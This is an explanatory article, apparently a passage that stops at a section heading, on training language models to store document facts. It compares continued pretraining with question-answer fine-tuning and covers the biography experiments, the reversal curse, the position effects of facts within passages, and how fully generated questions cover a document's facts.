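# Teaching a Language Model the Contents of Documents: Continued Pretraining Compared with Fine-Tuning on Question-Answer Pairs

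## The task and the two ways of training on documents

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns facts that it can later state without consulting a source. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge because the model stores them in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge doesn't include a company's internal handbook or any film that came out after the developers gathered their text. The model also often fails to learn facts that the text mentioned only once or twice.

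Further training based on documents that contain the missing facts can fill such gaps. Continued pretraining (CPT) trains the model to predict the unaltered passages token by token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on questions and target answers written from the passages, now usually by another language model. The names vary between papers. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) call CPT "unsupervised fine-tuning" in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, while Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) call SFT on question-answer pairs "instruction-tuning" in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*.

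### The task

Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) state the task clearly in *Inject, Align, Recover*. They start from a fixed collection of documents and have a language model write question-answer pairs from it. They use most of the pairs for training (14,258 for one of their two collections) and hold out the other 750 for the test. For each held-out question, the trained model sees only the question and must answer from its weights.

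This is a closed-book test. In an open-book test, which some papers call the oracle setting, the prompt (the text that the model receives before it answers) also contains the document that holds the answer. Most working systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks passages from the collection and puts them in the prompt, so a right answer also depends on the search finding the right passage. The three tests measure different abilities, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

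Jiang and colleagues measured how large the gap between closed-book and open-book scores can be before any new training. They collected Wikipedia articles on subjects from 2023, which Llama-2, a model Meta released that year, had probably not seen, and had a language model write roughly five questions on each article. The smaller Llama-2 gave exactly the expected answer to 9.5% of the test questions closed-book and 72.2% with the article in the prompt. Training on the documents is meant to raise the closed-book score towards the open-book score.

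Retrieval can put the article in the prompt, but one reason to train its contents into the weights instead is that retrieval gives the model more text to read for each question. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra reading at about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text, roughly words) per question for short company reports and 11,000 for long patient records. A system repeats this reading for every question unless it caches the text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) also cites the delay and storage that a search index adds.

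Privacy is another motive for training a model on documents instead of retrieving them. A cloud retrieval system needs the documents as readable text. In *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regard that as a risk for contracts and medical records. Training does not guarantee privacy, however, because the model can memorise personal details. According to *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), training on a small specialist dataset may reduce this memorisation but does not remove the risk.

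The third hope is that a model will combine facts more freely once it has learned them all. Lin and colleagues suggest this for indirect questions, and *MeMo* (2026) describes retrieval systems as weak at joining information spread over several documents. The evidence is mixed. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that models relying only on knowledge in their weights did much worse than models given retrieved text on questions that needed several passages. But the methods they tested turn each passage into a separate small set of weight changes and then add these up, so the result is only weak evidence about a model that trains on a whole collection at once. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, present training on a small corpus as a complement to retrieval.

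### Tokens, updates and starting models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name or a long number takes several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The basic training method, next-token prediction, adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable.

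The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, one in a hundred gives about 4.6, and certainty gives zero. The loss is the average penalty over a text. Perplexity, $e^{\text{loss}}$, puts the loss on a more readable scale. A perplexity of 2 means that the model does as well as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. A perplexity of 1 means that it predicts every token with certainty, which in practice happens when it has memorised the text.

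Training programs average the loss over a batch of examples, then move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and steps that are too large can damage what the model already knew, which is usually called forgetting. An epoch is one pass over the training data. In the SFT runs of Kou and colleagues, a batch holds 64 pairs, so one epoch over 14,258 pairs takes about 220 updates, and the standard run lasts three epochs at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Their CPT runs last sixteen epochs. Jiang and colleagues used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for documents and a sixth of that for question-answer pairs, because a batch of pairs contains fewer tokens.

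Full fine-tuning moves every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix $W$ it learns two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model then computes with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

up to a scaling factor. The width of the narrow matrices is the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas $B$ and $A$ at rank 16 together hold about 131,000. The added matrices form an adapter, a small file that an operator can load or remove without touching the model. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, went as far as to train a separate adapter for each of 150 films.

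Comparisons of CPT with SFT also do not always use the same starting model. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and responses, so it answers. In the main results of Kou and colleagues, the SFT run starts from an instruction-tuned model, while the run that applies CPT and then SFT starts from the corresponding base model. As they point out, a difference between the two runs' scores therefore reflects both the training method and the starting model.

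### The two loss functions

Both methods use the same loss per token, but they differ in which tokens are included in the loss and in what text the model is given before predicting them.

For CPT, let a passage consist of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The loss is the average over all of them:

$$L_{\text{CPT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[-\ln P_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\bigr].$$

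Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $P_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $w_i$ given the tokens before it. The passage is both the model's input and the text it is trained to predict, with no questions included.

For SFT, let $q$ be a question and let its answer consist of the $m$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$. The loss is the average over the answer alone:

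$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bigl[-\ln P_\theta(a_j \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})\bigr].$$

In fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, the question is part of the input, but the loss is computed only on the answer. The source passage is not in the input, so the model can lower the loss only by producing the answer from its weights.

Some methods that go by these names don't fit the formulas. The supervised fine-tuning of Yang and colleagues trains a classifier to pick one of four or eight given options, and the loss is computed on that choice. Picking an option is easier to learn than writing out the answer, and a high score is weaker evidence that the model could state the fact unprompted. Other methods mix the two. One of the training formats of Kou and colleagues pairs a short instruction to read with an entire document as the target "answer", so the data look like SFT but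 the loss covers the whole text, as in CPT. In one of the methods that Tang, Ni and colleagues examined, each training example joins a document, a question and the answer, and the loss covers all three.

### An invented example

The following notice is invented, as are the library and the people in it. No model can have met these facts before.

> The Orsel Valley Library will close its main building on 3 March 2031 so that builders can replace the roof. The work should take eleven weeks and cost 240,000 euros. Ilse Brandt, the head librarian, will meanwhile run a temporary branch at 14 Mill Street with about 6,000 of the library's books. Readers need not hurry to return books, since every loan now runs until 30 May. The staff thank everyone for their patience and are sorry for the trouble.

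The notice is about 120 tokens long, depending on the tokenizer, and contains eight facts worth asking about. Suppose the person preparing the SFT data writes five questions.

| Fact in the notice | Question in the SFT data | Target answer | Answer tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing date | When will the Orsel Valley Library close its main building? | 3 March 2031 | 6 |
| Reason | Why will the Orsel Valley Library close the building? | To replace the roof | 4 |
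| Length of the work | How long should the work at the Orsel Valley Library take? | Eleven weeks | 2 |
| Head librarian | Who is the head librarian of the Orsel Valley Library? | Ilse Brandt | 4 |
| Address of the branch | Where is the temporary branch of the Orsel Valley Library? | 14 Mill Street | 4 |
| Cost | none | none | 0 |
| Books at the branch | none | none | 0 |
| End of loans | none | none | 0 |

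Under CPT, the loss is an equally weighted average over all 120 or so tokens. Only about thirty of them spell out the eight facts. The other ninety are connecting words, including the whole apology at the end.

Under SFT, about 20 tokens carry loss, while the 60 or so tokens in the five questions carry none. Each of the 20 belongs to a fact that somebody might ask for, so the training signal is far more concentrated than under CPT. But the cost of the roof, the number of books and the end of the loan period appear in neither the questions nor the answers, so a model trained only on these pairs never sees them, however many epochs the training lasts. The coverage of this SFT data, meaning the share of the document's facts that it asks about or states, is five out of eight, whereas CPT covers all eight. More questions would raise SFT coverage, and a language model can write them cheaply, but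 it might not ask about every fact.

The two methods also train the model to produce the same fact in different contexts. In CPT, the model learns to produce the name Ilse Brandt after reading two sentences about a roof. In SFT, it learns to produce the name after a question about the head librarian, which is much closer to the format of a closed-book test. Using a stored fact to answer a question worded differently from the training text is called extraction. It can fail even when the model has stored the fact, and models that have memorised their passages almost perfectly still miss many questions about them.

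Failures of coverage and failures of extraction look the same in a test score. For example, the held-out questions "What will the new roof cost?" and "On what day does the library's main building shut?" are both absent from the SFT data. After SFT on the five pairs, a wrong answer about the cost is to be expected, because the pairs leave that fact out. This is a failure of coverage. A wrong answer about the closing day would be a failure of extraction, meaning that the model had learned the answer to one question but could not use the fact when the question was worded differently. After CPT on the notice, a wrong answer to either question could not be blamed on missing data, because the notice states both facts.

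## What training on passages stores, and why the model may still fail to answer

After continued pretraining, a model can fail to answer questions about its training passages because it learns each fact as the continuation of the words before it in the passage, and the wording of a question is usually different.

### How a fact attaches to the words before it

In the invented library notice, "Ilse Brandt, the head librarian" follows the sentence about the cost of the roof. When the model is trained to predict "Ilse", its input is the notice up to "240,000 euros". The model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight, to turn these tokens into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The hidden state determines the probability of every possible next token. If "Ilse" gets a low probability, the update changes the model's parameters so that this hidden state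 gives "Ilse" a higher probability.

The loss does not determine which earlier words the prediction should depend on. A human reader would connect the name with the library, but the phrase "240,000 euros" probably occurs in no other document in the collection, so it predicts the name just as well. As long as the model sees only one version of the notice, it can bring the perplexity down to 1 by relying on either the library or the phrase.

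The closed-book question needs a probability that training never touched directly. Training on the notice raises

$$P(\text{Ilse Brandt} \mid \text{the notice up to "240,000 euros"}),$$

whereas the test depends on

$$P(\text{Ilse Brandt} \mid \text{"Who is the head librarian of the Orsel Valley Library?"}).$$

Raising the probability of the answer in the passage also raises it after the question only if the two hidden states share whatever the model linked the answer to. A question that contains the library's name may lead to the answer if the model linked the answer to the library, but not if it linked the answer to the price.

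Word order adds another difficulty. In the notice the name comes before the post, so the model learns to predict "the head librarian" after "Ilse Brandt", but to answer the question it has to predict the name from the post.

### The biography experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people, so that no answer could come from earlier training. A program generated 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. It then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, about 73 tokens long, picking each sentence from roughly fifty templates. In the basic version, each person had one biography, the six facts always came in the same order, and the full name appeared only in the first sentence.

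The models first trained on all the biographies, then went through supervised fine-tuning on questions about half of the people. They were tested on the same six kinds of question about the other half. They had seen no questions about those people, so a right answer had to come from the biographies.

When trained on one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they answered nearly all questions about those people correctly but averaged 9.7% on questions about the other half. More than half of that average came from the birth date, which always directly followed the name in the biographies. The models got it right 33% of the time. A model of 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes over the data did not help, nor did a wide range of fine-tuning settings. LoRA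 updates, which change the model very little, raised the score only slightly, so forgetting during fine-tuning was not the main cause.

When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text, giving each person five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy on the same test rose to 96.6%. Five wordings with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41%, and five random orders of the same six sentences gave 70%. Replacing "she" or "he" with the person's full name in every sentence also helped.

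Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where the models kept the facts. A probe is a small classifier trained on a finished model's hidden states to see which facts it can predict from them at a given point in the text. In models that had seen one biography per person, a probe placed after the person's name predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time. Its accuracy stayed near that level through the birth date, birth city and university, and jumped to nearly 100% only at the token just before the employer's name. The model had attached the employer to everything that came before it in the biography, which they compare to flawed reasoning such as "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, hence works at Meta". In models that had seen five varied biographies per person, the probe predicted all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them, so the model had attached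 them to the name.

Another version of the data kept some pairs of sentences in a fixed order, such as the employer before the employer's city, and shuffled the rest. The probes then predicted the city much more accurately after the employer had appeared in the text. So even with moderately varied text, a model attaches a fact to a neighbouring one that reliably comes before it.

A second kind of probe gave the model only a person's full name, and its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. If training on the biographies had not linked the facts to the name, fine-tuning on questions afterwards did not create that link.

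Only some of the people needed varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. It seems that a model can learn from some people's biographies to attach facts to names, and then store facts about other people in the same way, if the texts have a similar form. Training from the start on a mix of the biographies and questions about half of the people also worked, with 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half.

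### The reversal curse

Varied wording does not remove the effect of word order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the original order.

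When new prompts kept the order of the training sentences, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time after training on description-first sentences and gave the right description 50.0% of the time after training on name-first sentences. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the prompts reversed the order, the scores fell to 0.1% and 0.0%. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", the model gave her name no higher probability than a random name when prompted with the film. It had therefore not stored a weak version of the reversed fact that a better prompt might bring out.

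The same models could easily reverse a fact when the sentence was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes and training settings. They also added facts about other celebrities in both orders, hoping the models would learn the pattern. None of this helped. A test on real people gave a similar result. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named, it identified the famous child only 33% of the time. That evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 trained on.

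*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to next-token prediction. The sentence "A is B" trains the model to predict B from a context that contains A, but not to predict A from a context that contains B, as the reverse question requires. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even after trillions of training tokens, because a few things come up very often in text and most come up rarely. A rare fact may appear in only one order.

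Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a transformer (the standard design of language models) with only one layer. After training on forward facts only, the model gives exactly the same score to every candidate answer to the reverse question. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", which real models do only approximately. They also found that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, without stating the reverse facts, raised a pretrained model of one billion parameters from near zero to 50% on reversed questions.

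Recent evidence suggests that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, on some facts in one direction, from A to B, and other facts in both. After ordinary next-token training, the model still scored near 0% on the reversed questions. They then added a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to predict A with B in view. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When they never blanked out A, accuracy fell back to 0%. Even in the models that succeeded, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell the pair from two unrelated facts. The test could detect only linear relations,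 so a more complicated link may still exist.

### Ordinary documents and a pretrained model

The biographies were artificial, and the models trained on them had no other knowledge. Jiang and colleagues ran the corresponding test with Llama-2 on the opening sections of 256 film articles from Wiki2023, their collection of Wikipedia articles about 2023. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on these for ten epochs and the 70-billion-parameter model for five, until the perplexity on the articles was close to 1. They mixed in 64 question-answer pairs because the models otherwise stopped answering in the expected format. In a further run, they also trained the models on 1,720 other film articles and then, for one epoch, on questions about those. They never trained the models on questions about the 256 test articles.

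The table shows the percentage of questions to which each model gave exactly the expected answer.

| Setting | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, before any new training | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Question only, after CPT on the articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| Question only, after CPT and then SFT on questions about other films | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Article in the prompt, no new training | 72.2 | 78.2 |

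Passage training closed about 29% of the gap between the closed-book and open-book scores for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. The SFT stage added a few points. Jiang and colleagues call the remaining shortfall the "perplexity curse", because a model that predicts the articles almost perfectly still can't answer most of the questions about them. Strict marking explains little of the shortfall. After passage training, the smaller model scores 31.6% on a more lenient measure that allows small differences in wording, compared with 27.6% on the strict one.

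Two other explanations also found little support. One is that the SFT stage makes the model forget the articles, but including the articles in that stage barely changed the score, which was 30.2% instead of 30.3%. The other is that too much of the training effort goes into connecting words, which make up most of the library notice. Jiang and colleagues tested this by halving the loss on every token that was not part of an answer, and the scores barely changed. Halving the loss is only a moderate change, so the result doesn't entirely rule out this explanation, but it suggests that the main problem lies elsewhere.

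Their own explanation is that sentences in a document depend on one another, so a model can store a fact only by working out what the sentence refers to. The article on the film *Oppenheimer* says "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without naming the film in that sentence. To answer "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" later, the model must have connected the editor with a title that appeared many sentences earlier. The biographies were difficult for the same reason when they gave the full name once and used "she" afterwards.

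Even so, 27.6% is far higher than one would expect from the biography experiments. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to Llama-2's pretraining, which included both ordinary documents and question-answer text. The model had therefore already partly learned to answer questions using facts stored in its weights. The celebrity experiment fits this explanation, because text about some people changed how the model stored facts about others.

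A direct check supports the same conclusion. Training Llama-2 7B on synthetic biographies made by the method of Allen-Zhu and Li raised its closed-book accuracy from 2.9% to 29.6%, compared with 95.2% when the biography was in the prompt. A model trained from scratch had reached 9.7% on single biographies even after fine-tuning on questions. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in more than the starting model.

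*Knowledge Acquisition through Continued Pretraining is Difficult* (Hoffbauer, Sawicki and colleagues, 2024) tested continued pretraining on text from a Reddit forum where historians answer questions, using models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The original pretraining and the size of the model affected factual accuracy much more than continued pretraining did, except when the researchers overfitted the model to the facts in the test.

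Accuracy can exceed the baseline of Jiang and colleagues. It varied with the number of epochs and the learning rate, and training on questions before the documents raised it considerably.

### Facts in the middle of a document

An average such as 27.6% hides large differences between the beginning and the rest of a document. *Beyond Memorization* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model with 774 million parameters. The researchers gave each Wikipedia paragraph an identifier, such as its title or a number, and trained the model until it could recite the paragraphs. Prompted with a number, it reproduced 95% of the test paragraphs exactly. They then numbered the sentences in each paragraph and asked the model for one chosen sentence. It succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 97.0% when the paragraph was in the prompt. Most of its successes without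 the paragraph in the prompt were opening sentences, so the model could recite a paragraph from the start but could rarely begin in the middle.

Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, found the same pattern in questions about ordinary articles. They built a dataset modeled on Wiki2023 and had a language model write each question from a single sentence, so they knew where in the article each answer was. They trained Llama-2 on the film articles together with questions about some of them, and tested it on questions about the others. The table gives the percentage of exact answers by the position of the sentence containing the answer.

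| Model and training | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary next-token training | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| 7B, with noise in the input | 60.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| 70B, ordinary next-token training | 65.3 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| 70B, with noise in the input | 70.8 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 36.0 |

Articles tend to open with simple facts, such as who made a film and when. Saito and colleagues suspect that later sentences contain harder ones, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy after the first sentence. To test whether position also matters, they moved the opening sentence of every article to the second, third, fourth or fifth place, trained a new model for each arrangement, and asked the same questions about that sentence. Accuracy still fell as the sentence moved back, so position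 has an effect of its own.

Saito and colleagues explained this result by measuring perplexity. On the whole rearranged articles, it was almost exactly 1 for every model. But on the moved sentence without the text before it, perplexity was higher the later the sentence had appeared in the training text. The model had learned the sentence as a continuation of the preceding text, which a question does not supply.

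Saito and colleagues added the noise shown in the table to address this problem. During training, they replaced some input tokens with random ones but left the prediction targets unchanged, so the model could not depend on the exact wording of the earlier text. Averaged over all positions, the smaller model's score rose from 14.9% to 30.4%, and the larger one's from 31.7% to 46.2%. Doubling the length of ordinary training helped mainly with opening sentences. Even with noise, there was still a large gap between training and the open-book setting. When ChatGPT judged the answers by meaning instead of exact wording, the best trained model reached 50.8%, while Llama-2 7B with the article in its prompt reached 90.6%.

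### A theory of how facts settle into the weights

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, offer a mathematical account of why varied wording helps and what happens when training continues on new passages. They assume that every training example states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for instance a person's name, a phrase meaning "studied", and a subject such as mathematics. The object is a single token. The model is a transformer with one layer and a simplified, linear form of attention. It computes the score of a candidate answer $o$ by adding up contributions from the tokens $s$ in the prompt:

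$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{s} z_s \, y_{o,s}.$$

Here $y_{o,s}$ is how strongly token $s$ supports the answer $o$, and $z_s$ is that token's attention weight. Under these assumptions, the model stores its facts in the values of $y_{o,s}$. Wang and colleagues also assume that these values change much faster during training than the attention weights, so they can treat attention as fixed while the values converge.

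They first show that $y_{o,s}$ moves towards a value that depends on how often the token and the answer occur together, and then fluctuates around it. In this model, then, a fact is a set of frequencies spread over separate tokens. The result for attention is that the quantity

$$\frac{z_s^2}{\eta_z} - \frac{1}{\eta_y}\sum_o y_{o,s}^2$$

stays constant throughout training, where $\eta_z$ and $\eta_y$ are the two learning rates. A token whose $y$ values grow large must therefore gain attention as well. A surname that occurs with only a few answers ends up with large values. A word such as "the" occurs with every answer, says little about any of them, and ends up with a low weight.

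The same reasoning applies to the phrases in a biography. If the collection describes each person only once, a phrase occurs with relatively few different answers and keeps a high weight, so the prediction fails when a question uses a different phrase. If the collection has several biographies per person, each phrase occurs with more answers, so its weight falls and the prediction depends more on the person's name.

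Wang and colleagues checked this on larger models with several layers. When trained on one biography per person, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B correctly predicted the first token of a fact about 96% of the time in those biographies, but 15.4% and 13.8% of the time in new biographies of the same people. When trained on five biographies per person, they were correct 94.7% and 95.1% of the time in new biographies, and they gave more of their attention to the names.

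According to the equations, the values of $y$ after continued pretraining depend only on the frequencies in the new collection, whatever the model knew before. A pretrained model should therefore learn new facts quickly and lose old ones, unless the new data include some of the old. Experiments with a second group of invented people matched this prediction.

The theory assumes that each example contains a single fact, so it cannot explain how a model attaches an employer to a birth date four sentences earlier, which was the main failure in the probes of Allen-Zhu and Li. It also adds up the contributions of separate tokens, but a full name can identify one person even when many people share the first name or the surname. Wang and colleagues say the biggest gap in their analysis is how several tokens combine into one concept. Their large controlled experiments used models of at most a billion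 parameters.

### What passage training does well

When a model fails to answer a question, the answer is often still in its weights. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-2 large answer questions about paragraphs it had memorised, with the identifier of the right paragraph in each question. It answered 21% to 27% of the questions exactly, depending on the kind of identifier. When it recited the paragraph before answering, it answered 55% to 60% exactly, compared with 73.7% for a model with the paragraph in its prompt. Reciting reproduces the text that leads up to the fact, so the model can take the answer from its own output.

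The gain from recitation depends on the model reciting the right paragraph. With no identifier, recitation raised accuracy only from 22.0% to 26.3%, and with a wrong identifier it lowered accuracy. A model can also memorise only a limited amount. Tested on strings of 25 random tokens, the same model reproduced over 70% of the test strings after training on 50,000 others, but almost none after training on more than 100,000, because training no longer converged.

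Within that limit, passage training covers every fact in the document. Nobody has to decide in advance which details matter, and a detail that no question writer would have thought to ask about counts as much in the loss as the title.

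## What training on question-answer pairs teaches, and what it leaves out

Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs avoids the main weakness of passage training because the model learns to produce each answer directly after a question, as a closed-book test requires. But the model learns only what the questions cover, and it may tie an answer too closely to one wording of the question.

### How a pair ties a fact to a question

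In the library example, the model reads "Who is the head librarian of the Orsel Valley Library?", and the loss depends on the probability it gives to "Ilse" and then to "Brandt". The only cues are the job title and the name of the library, which someone looking for the answer would also mention. The cost of the roof comes before the librarian's name in the notice, but it is not in the question, so the model cannot learn to use it as a cue.

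The strength of each update depends on how far the model still is from the right answer. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score $z$ for every possible next token. If the correct token ends up with probability $p$, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

Raising the score lowers the loss at a rate of 0.99 when the probability is 0.01, but at a rate of only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. So once the model is almost certain of "Ilse" after this exact question, repeating the pair changes the model very little. This is true even if the model would not give the name after "Who runs the Orsel Valley Library?", because the loss does not depend on how it answers that other wording.

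The five pairs in the example also show how a model can reach a low loss without properly learning the facts. The questions begin with "When", "Why", "How long", "Who" and "Where", so in this small dataset the opening words alone identify the answer. A model could learn to write "Ilse Brandt" after any question that starts with "Who". That shortcut would be useless with thousands of pairs, but a model could still learn to link a distinctive phrase to an answer. Yang and colleagues warn that a higher score after SFT may reflect knowledge of the facts or familiarity with the pattern of the answers, and that the two are hard to separate.

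The five pairs leave out three of the notice's facts, and they do little to teach a fact that appears only in a question. "Where is the temporary branch of the Orsel Valley Library?" presupposes a temporary branch, but training computes no loss on the question's tokens, so the model gets no practice in stating that the branch exists. The pair about the head librarian trains the model only to give the name when asked about the post. The experiments on the reversal curse give little reason to expect a good answer to "What is Ilse Brandt's job?"

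Longer target answers can include more facts. If the answer were "Ilse Brandt, who is also running the branch at 14 Mill Street", the loss would include the address too. But the model would learn the address as a continuation of the name, much as it does when trained on a passage.

### Tasks that put the fact in the input

SFT doesn't have to use questions. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) wrote 126 short statements about recent events such as the 2024 Olympic Games and turned each into four kinds of training example: a question with its answer, the statement with its most important part blanked out, a request to translate the statement from French into English, and a request to convert it into JSON, a structured data format. They fine-tuned five models separately on each kind. They then asked reworded questions that shared almost no words with the training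 questions except names, and broader questions that required the fact without asking for it directly.

The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the five models.

| Training task | What the input contains | Reworded questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | The question | 53 | 24 |
| Filling in a blank | The statement without its key part | 34 | 15 |
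| Conversion to JSON | The whole statement | 20 | 16 |
| Translation | The whole statement, in French | 16 | 12 |

In their summary, Jan and colleagues report averages on reworded questions of 48% for question answering, 32% for fill-in-the-blank, 20% for conversion to JSON and 17% for translation. Their abstract gives 48% for question answering and fill-in-the-blank together, which overstates the fill-in-the-blank result but doesn't change the ranking.

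Some models could answer a few of the questions before any training. For the four models with a published starting score, training on question answering raised the score by 33 to 59 percentage points, and training on translation raised it by 6 to 15.

Jan and colleagues attribute the gap to how much understanding each task demands, but the loss suggests a simpler reason. In translation and JSON conversion, the input already contains the fact, so the model can predict the target by copying or translating and has little need to store the fact. In question answering and blank filling, the model has to supply the missing part from its weights. Blank filling probably scores lower than question answering because the rest of the statement acts as a cue that is missing from the test question.

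Larger models retained more from every task. Across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the score after training on question-answer pairs rose from 38% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72% at 72 billion, and the score after training on translation rose from 13% to 34%.

The broader questions are harder to interpret because a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to the new fact. One requires the model to list all the American presidents who faced an assassination attempt, when the training data covered only the attempts on Donald Trump.

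### Facts that no question covers

Question-answer pairs often leave out facts from the source document, even when a strong model writes many questions. Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using six Wikipedia articles on sports championships. Five of the events took place in 2023, after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version they used. The sixth was the 2018 football World Cup, which the model already knew well. They fine-tuned GPT-4 with LoRA for three epochs, computing the loss only on the answers.

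In one version of the data, GPT-4 wrote question-answer pairs about each section of an article until they held ten times as many tokens as the section. Mecklenburg and colleagues drew smaller sets from these pairs, at one and five times the length of the text. Before training, GPT-4 scored between 6.1% and 24.2% on held-out questions about the five recent events, written in the same way. Training on the smallest set more than doubled each score. Going from one to five times the length raised scores further, by as much as 78.6% of the earlier score on the golf tournament. Going from five to ten times raised them by between 1% on college basketball and 26.8% on cricket.

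To measure what the questions covered, the researchers had GPT-4 break each article into single facts, then matched questions to facts by similarity in meaning. Even in the largest question sets, about 20% of the facts matched no question, while one fact in the overview of the women's World Cup matched more than 25. The exact share of unmatched facts depends on the similarity threshold they chose, but GPT-4 clearly wrote many questions about some facts and skipped others.

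The held-out questions missed much of this problem because GPT-4 had written them in the same way as the training questions and tended to skip the same facts in both. Mecklenburg and colleagues therefore wrote a second test with a question for every fact. Models trained on the sets of five times the length scored 12.8% to 37.3% lower on it, relative to their scores on the original test. The score for the 2018 World Cup fell by at most 10%, because GPT-4 already knew the facts that its questions had skipped.

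The alternative is to build the training data fact by fact. GPT-4 first lists the facts, with full names in place of pronouns, and then writes ten different pairs about each one. For the library notice, the cost of the roof would become a separate statement with its own questions. When Mecklenburg and colleagues increased the number of pairs per fact from one to five to ten, no article's score dropped at either step. With the other method, the score on the 2018 World Cup had fallen with the largest training set.

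This comparison doesn't isolate coverage, because the fact-by-fact sets were also about twice as large in tokens. A further check does show that variety in the questions matters. Mecklenburg and colleagues compared ten pairs per fact for three epochs with five pairs per fact for six epochs, roughly the same amount of training. The ten-pair set did better on all six articles, though on some of them by only 3% to 5%. None of their fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 with a search over the article sections.

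*AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well a language model can write training data that teaches another model new facts. The first model reads a corpus and writes examples to train the second, whose knowledge ends in 1930. The loss and training settings stay fixed, so any difference in the result comes from the data. The test covers 1,000 later facts, a hundred from each decade, as well as earlier facts that the second model should not lose.

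### New wordings of a learned question

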